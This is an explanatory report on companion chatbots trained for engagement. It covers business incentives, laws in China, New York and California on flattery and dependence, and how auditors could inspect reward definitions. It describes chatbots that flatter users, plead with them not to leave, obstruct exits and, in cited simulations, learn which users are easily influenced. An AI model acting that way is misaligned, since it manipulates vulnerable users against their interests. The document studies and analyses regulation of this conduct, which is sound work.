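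Leaving a default alone is weak evidence that someone agrees with it, because people rarely open the settings. To choose between defaults, a developer could randomly assign new users to a more candid or a less candid version, or to different time limits, then compare their next-day ratings and later well-being rather than how many kept each default.

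## Commercial costs and legal limits

How much a company would lose by rewarding a chatbot for users' long-term benefit depends partly on how the company makes money. With a flat subscription, it earns nothing extra from longer conversations, and every reply uses computing power, so subscribers who chat less are more profitable if they renew. Advertising revenue depends more directly on time spent, because longer conversations have room for more ads. In-app purchases, such as virtual gifts, depend on the user feeling like spending, which a companion can prompt by asking for a purchase.

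An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A user chats for 30 hours a month, which costs the company 6 cents an hour. The user brings in either $10 a month from a subscription or 30 cents an hour from ads. One user in ten leaves each month, so the average user stays for ten months.

| Change to the chatbot | Profit per subscriber | Profit per user, from ads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $82 | $72 |
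| Conversations become 20% shorter | $86 | $58 |
| 15% of users leave each month | $55 | $48 |

Shorter conversations reduce profit only for the company that sells ads, but losing users sooner costs either company a third of its profit. A subscription business therefore has a strong reason to reward retention but little reason to reward session length for its own sake. The two business models are more alike if the subscription app limits free users' messages and charges to remove the limit, because longer chats then bring in subscribers.

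### Why the costs may be higher than on a feed

The rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed the time users spent on each platform by about half a minute a day or less. Users who see fewer hostile posts still have friends and news to come back for. But a companion chatbot that helps a user see friends again may lose that user entirely.

A companion company also can't count on use eventually recovering, as it did at Facebook and YouTube after they began ranking for quality. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer an affirming chatbot. A user annoyed by a candid companion can switch to a flattering rival. Nobody has published a test of how many customers a companion would lose this way.

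Some improvements would probably cost little. A company that stops its chatbot from pleading with users to stay may even keep more of them, judging by what people told De Freitas and colleagues.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on children and chatbots, lists several changes that companies have made under pressure. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, and OpenAI announced parental controls after a similar suit. Meta introduced parental controls that include daily time limits. These measures restrict who uses a chatbot, for how long or with which features, but none of those listed changes what a company rewards its chatbot for. OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media also proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots, which they later dropped. A company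 might accept a rule more readily than a voluntary change, since a rule would also stop its rivals from flattering users.

### Disclosure and crisis laws

The earliest US laws on companion chatbots don't regulate what the chatbots optimize. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. It requires a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*) and a notice at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human (Counsel Stack, *N.Y. General Business § 1702*, 2026).

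The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, imposes similar duties and also requires break reminders for users the company knows are minors. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A regulator can check all of this from the app and the reports, but a company could comply fully and still train its chatbot to prolong every conversation.

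An earlier draft of the law included a duty to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to *SB 243*, a California Assembly committee analysis. The draft also required regular outside audits. Two trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill, and neither provision is in the final law.

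Three laws from 2026 come closer to the objective:

| Law | In force | Users it protects | Most relevant clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Adults and minors | Providers may not make dependence a goal of the service |
| New York's S9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Minors | No replies that optimize engagement over safety guardrails |
| California's SB 1119 | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | Minors | Reasonable measures against discouraging breaks or urging frequent return |

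An adult in New York or California will therefore have little protection under these laws from a companion trained for engagement, unless the company fails to establish the user's age.

### China's ban on dependence as a goal

China's measures cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide the public with continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools that don't involve such interaction. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins considers the measures unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

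Article 10 is the clearest attempt in any of these laws to regulate the objective. According to the full Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers must not adopt "service goals" such as replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or leading users into addiction or dependence.

But hardly any company would describe its goal that way. A developer could train for engagement and truthfully say that its goal is entertainment. To show otherwise, a regulator would need evidence of what the company knew, such as a test in which dependence rose, followed by a decision to release that version anyway.

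Article 8 adds a ban based partly on effects. Providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. It also bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, interprets this as covering improper encouragement to spend money, which would limit how a companion can sell in-app purchases.

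Article 19 is much easier to check. When a user asks to leave, including by typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. A regulator could copy the audit by De Freitas and colleagues and send each app 200 scripted goodbyes. Even if an app passed all 200 tests, its true failure rate could be up to about 1.5%, so a large app would need a bigger sample.

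Providers must also submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, change it significantly, or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, among other things. Provincial regulators review the assessment reports every year and can inspect a provider that hasn't carried out a proper assessment. A separate regulation requires providers to file their algorithms. But the measures don't list reward definitions or launch criteria among the contents of the assessment.

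Where no other law sets a penalty, the largest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. At $10 a month, 250 subscribers would bring in that much in a year. An order to stop the service would matter far more than the fine. App stores must also check that companion apps have completed their assessments.

Chen Liang, dean of an AI law school in Chongqing, expects the rules to move companies away from excessive engagement (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). The rules have been in force for less than five months, so it is too early to tell whether they will.

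### New York and California rules on replies to minors

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) contrasts China's attention to the values built into a product with American laws that mostly guard against suicide and self-harm. That contrast fits the 2025 laws better than the 2026 laws.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18. It applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, except limited tools such as customer-service bots, so it should cover general assistants. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul presented the act as building on the state's law against addictive social media feeds.

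One clause bans replies that "optimize user engagement" in a way that supersedes the chatbot's safety guardrails. Companies usually write their own guardrails, so the clause restricts a company less if its guardrails are weak. The clause also applies to replies, and a reply doesn't reveal what reward the chatbot was trained to maximize.

Other clauses may do more to change training. The law bans flattery and unprompted questions about the user's emotions. A company facing penalties of up to $25,000 per violation has a good reason to stop rewarding such replies in training, even though the law has no clause about rewards. The law also bars a companion from using personal information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. That would make it harder for a companion to learn which users are easily influenced, as the chatbot did in the simulations by Williams and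 colleagues. But it could prevent a companion from asking a teenager how yesterday's quarrel turned out, though it might still allow a plain request to rate yesterday's conversation.

New York requires no audits, but the attorney general can act on complaints, and investigators could pose as teenagers to see how a chatbot replies. If the state wins, a court can order the company to give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

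California's SB 1119, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is more specific about behaviour. Companies that admit minors must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or soliciting purchases by presenting them as necessary to keep the relationship going. By default, a child gets at most an hour per session and two hours a day, with push notifications off, and only a parent can change these settings. The time limits cap what a company can gain from longer chats with children, whatever it optimizes the chatbot for. The law still permits some advertising during a session, including ads based on interests the child has just expressed.

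According to the committee's analysis, the June 2026 draft defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated the user's preferences with the "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The final law instead refers to excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context. The new wording no longer ties sycophancy to optimizing engagement, but it is easier to enforce. A regulator can judge a reply from the transcript, whereas the draft would have required evidence about the company's purpose or the reply's effect on use.

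Unlike New York, California requires independent audits, the first by January 2029 for existing products and then every two years. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Auditors get the documents they reasonably need and must describe how the company tested its safeguards. Those documents could include reward definitions if the company relies on training to prevent flattery, but the law doesn't explicitly require them.

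### What an outsider would need to see

An outsider would need evidence from each level at which a company can use a signal to find out what a companion chatbot is optimized for. The first evidence needed is the reward definitions, including what counts as success under each label, how much weight the label has and which users supplied the data. "User satisfaction" could mean a thumbs-up, a rating the next day or a return visit.

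An auditor could also test a reward model without seeing its parameters. The auditor might write 400 pairs of replies to a user's goodbye. One reply in each pair would accept the goodbye, and the other would hint that there was more to say. The company would then score every reply with its model. If the hinting reply scored higher in 60% of pairs, with a margin of error of about 5 points, the auditor would have good evidence that this part of the reward favours keeping people in the chat.

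Launch decisions can favour engagement even when the reward doesn't, so an auditor would also need the launch records, including those for versions the company rejected. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, these records should show both the testers' objections and the users' response.

Results from long holdout tests would show whether users were better off, provided the company also reported the size of the test and how many people dropped out. Regulators can't reasonably demand this of every company. If one in ten people respond, ruling out a harm of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 126,000 invitations, which is more than the total number of users at a company that just meets China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users.

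The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand internal information without first alleging a violation. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm. The orders are part of a study, so they don't forbid anything.

Lawsuits are another way to obtain internal documents. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws. 段 and colleagues report that in a Florida case against Character.AI, a federal court allowed claims about the app's design to proceed under product liability law. If courts treat a reward as part of a product's design, plaintiffs could ask to see it, though this is an inference from an early ruling.

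### Trade secrets and vague terms

Companies can reasonably object to publishing everything, because a rival could copy a carefully tuned reward and the training data may contain intimate conversations. California's law lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking and redact trade secrets from the reports they give the attorney general. Those reports stay confidential, and the public sees only a high-level summary. A company could therefore reveal its objective to an auditor without users ever learning it.

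Secrecy is harder to justify for the definitions themselves. Chai published the labels it trained on, Meta published its measures of breadth and depth, and X published ranking code. Disclosure may be safer for a chatbot than for a feed, because spammers can use a feed's weights to write posts that rank well, but nobody outside the company writes a chatbot's replies.

Industry groups have also objected to the cost. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the duties in SB 1119 overly prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said they would fall disproportionately on startups. Both groups were objecting to the version before the committee in July 2026.

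Some people outside the industry also object to the vague terms. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. She said this raises questions about where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that China's measures also need clearer definitions. A cautious company might respond to vague rules by making its chatbot cold, which could deprive some lonely users of a conversation that helps them.

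A more precise rule could forbid training on predicted session length or return visits. An auditor could check compliance from the training records, but the company could train on thumbs-up clicks instead and still produce a flattering chatbot. Regulators could instead require each company to state publicly which signals it rewards and which measures decide its releases. Each company could still choose its own objective. If its records contradicted its statement, a regulator could pursue it for deceiving customers without having to define flattery or dependence.
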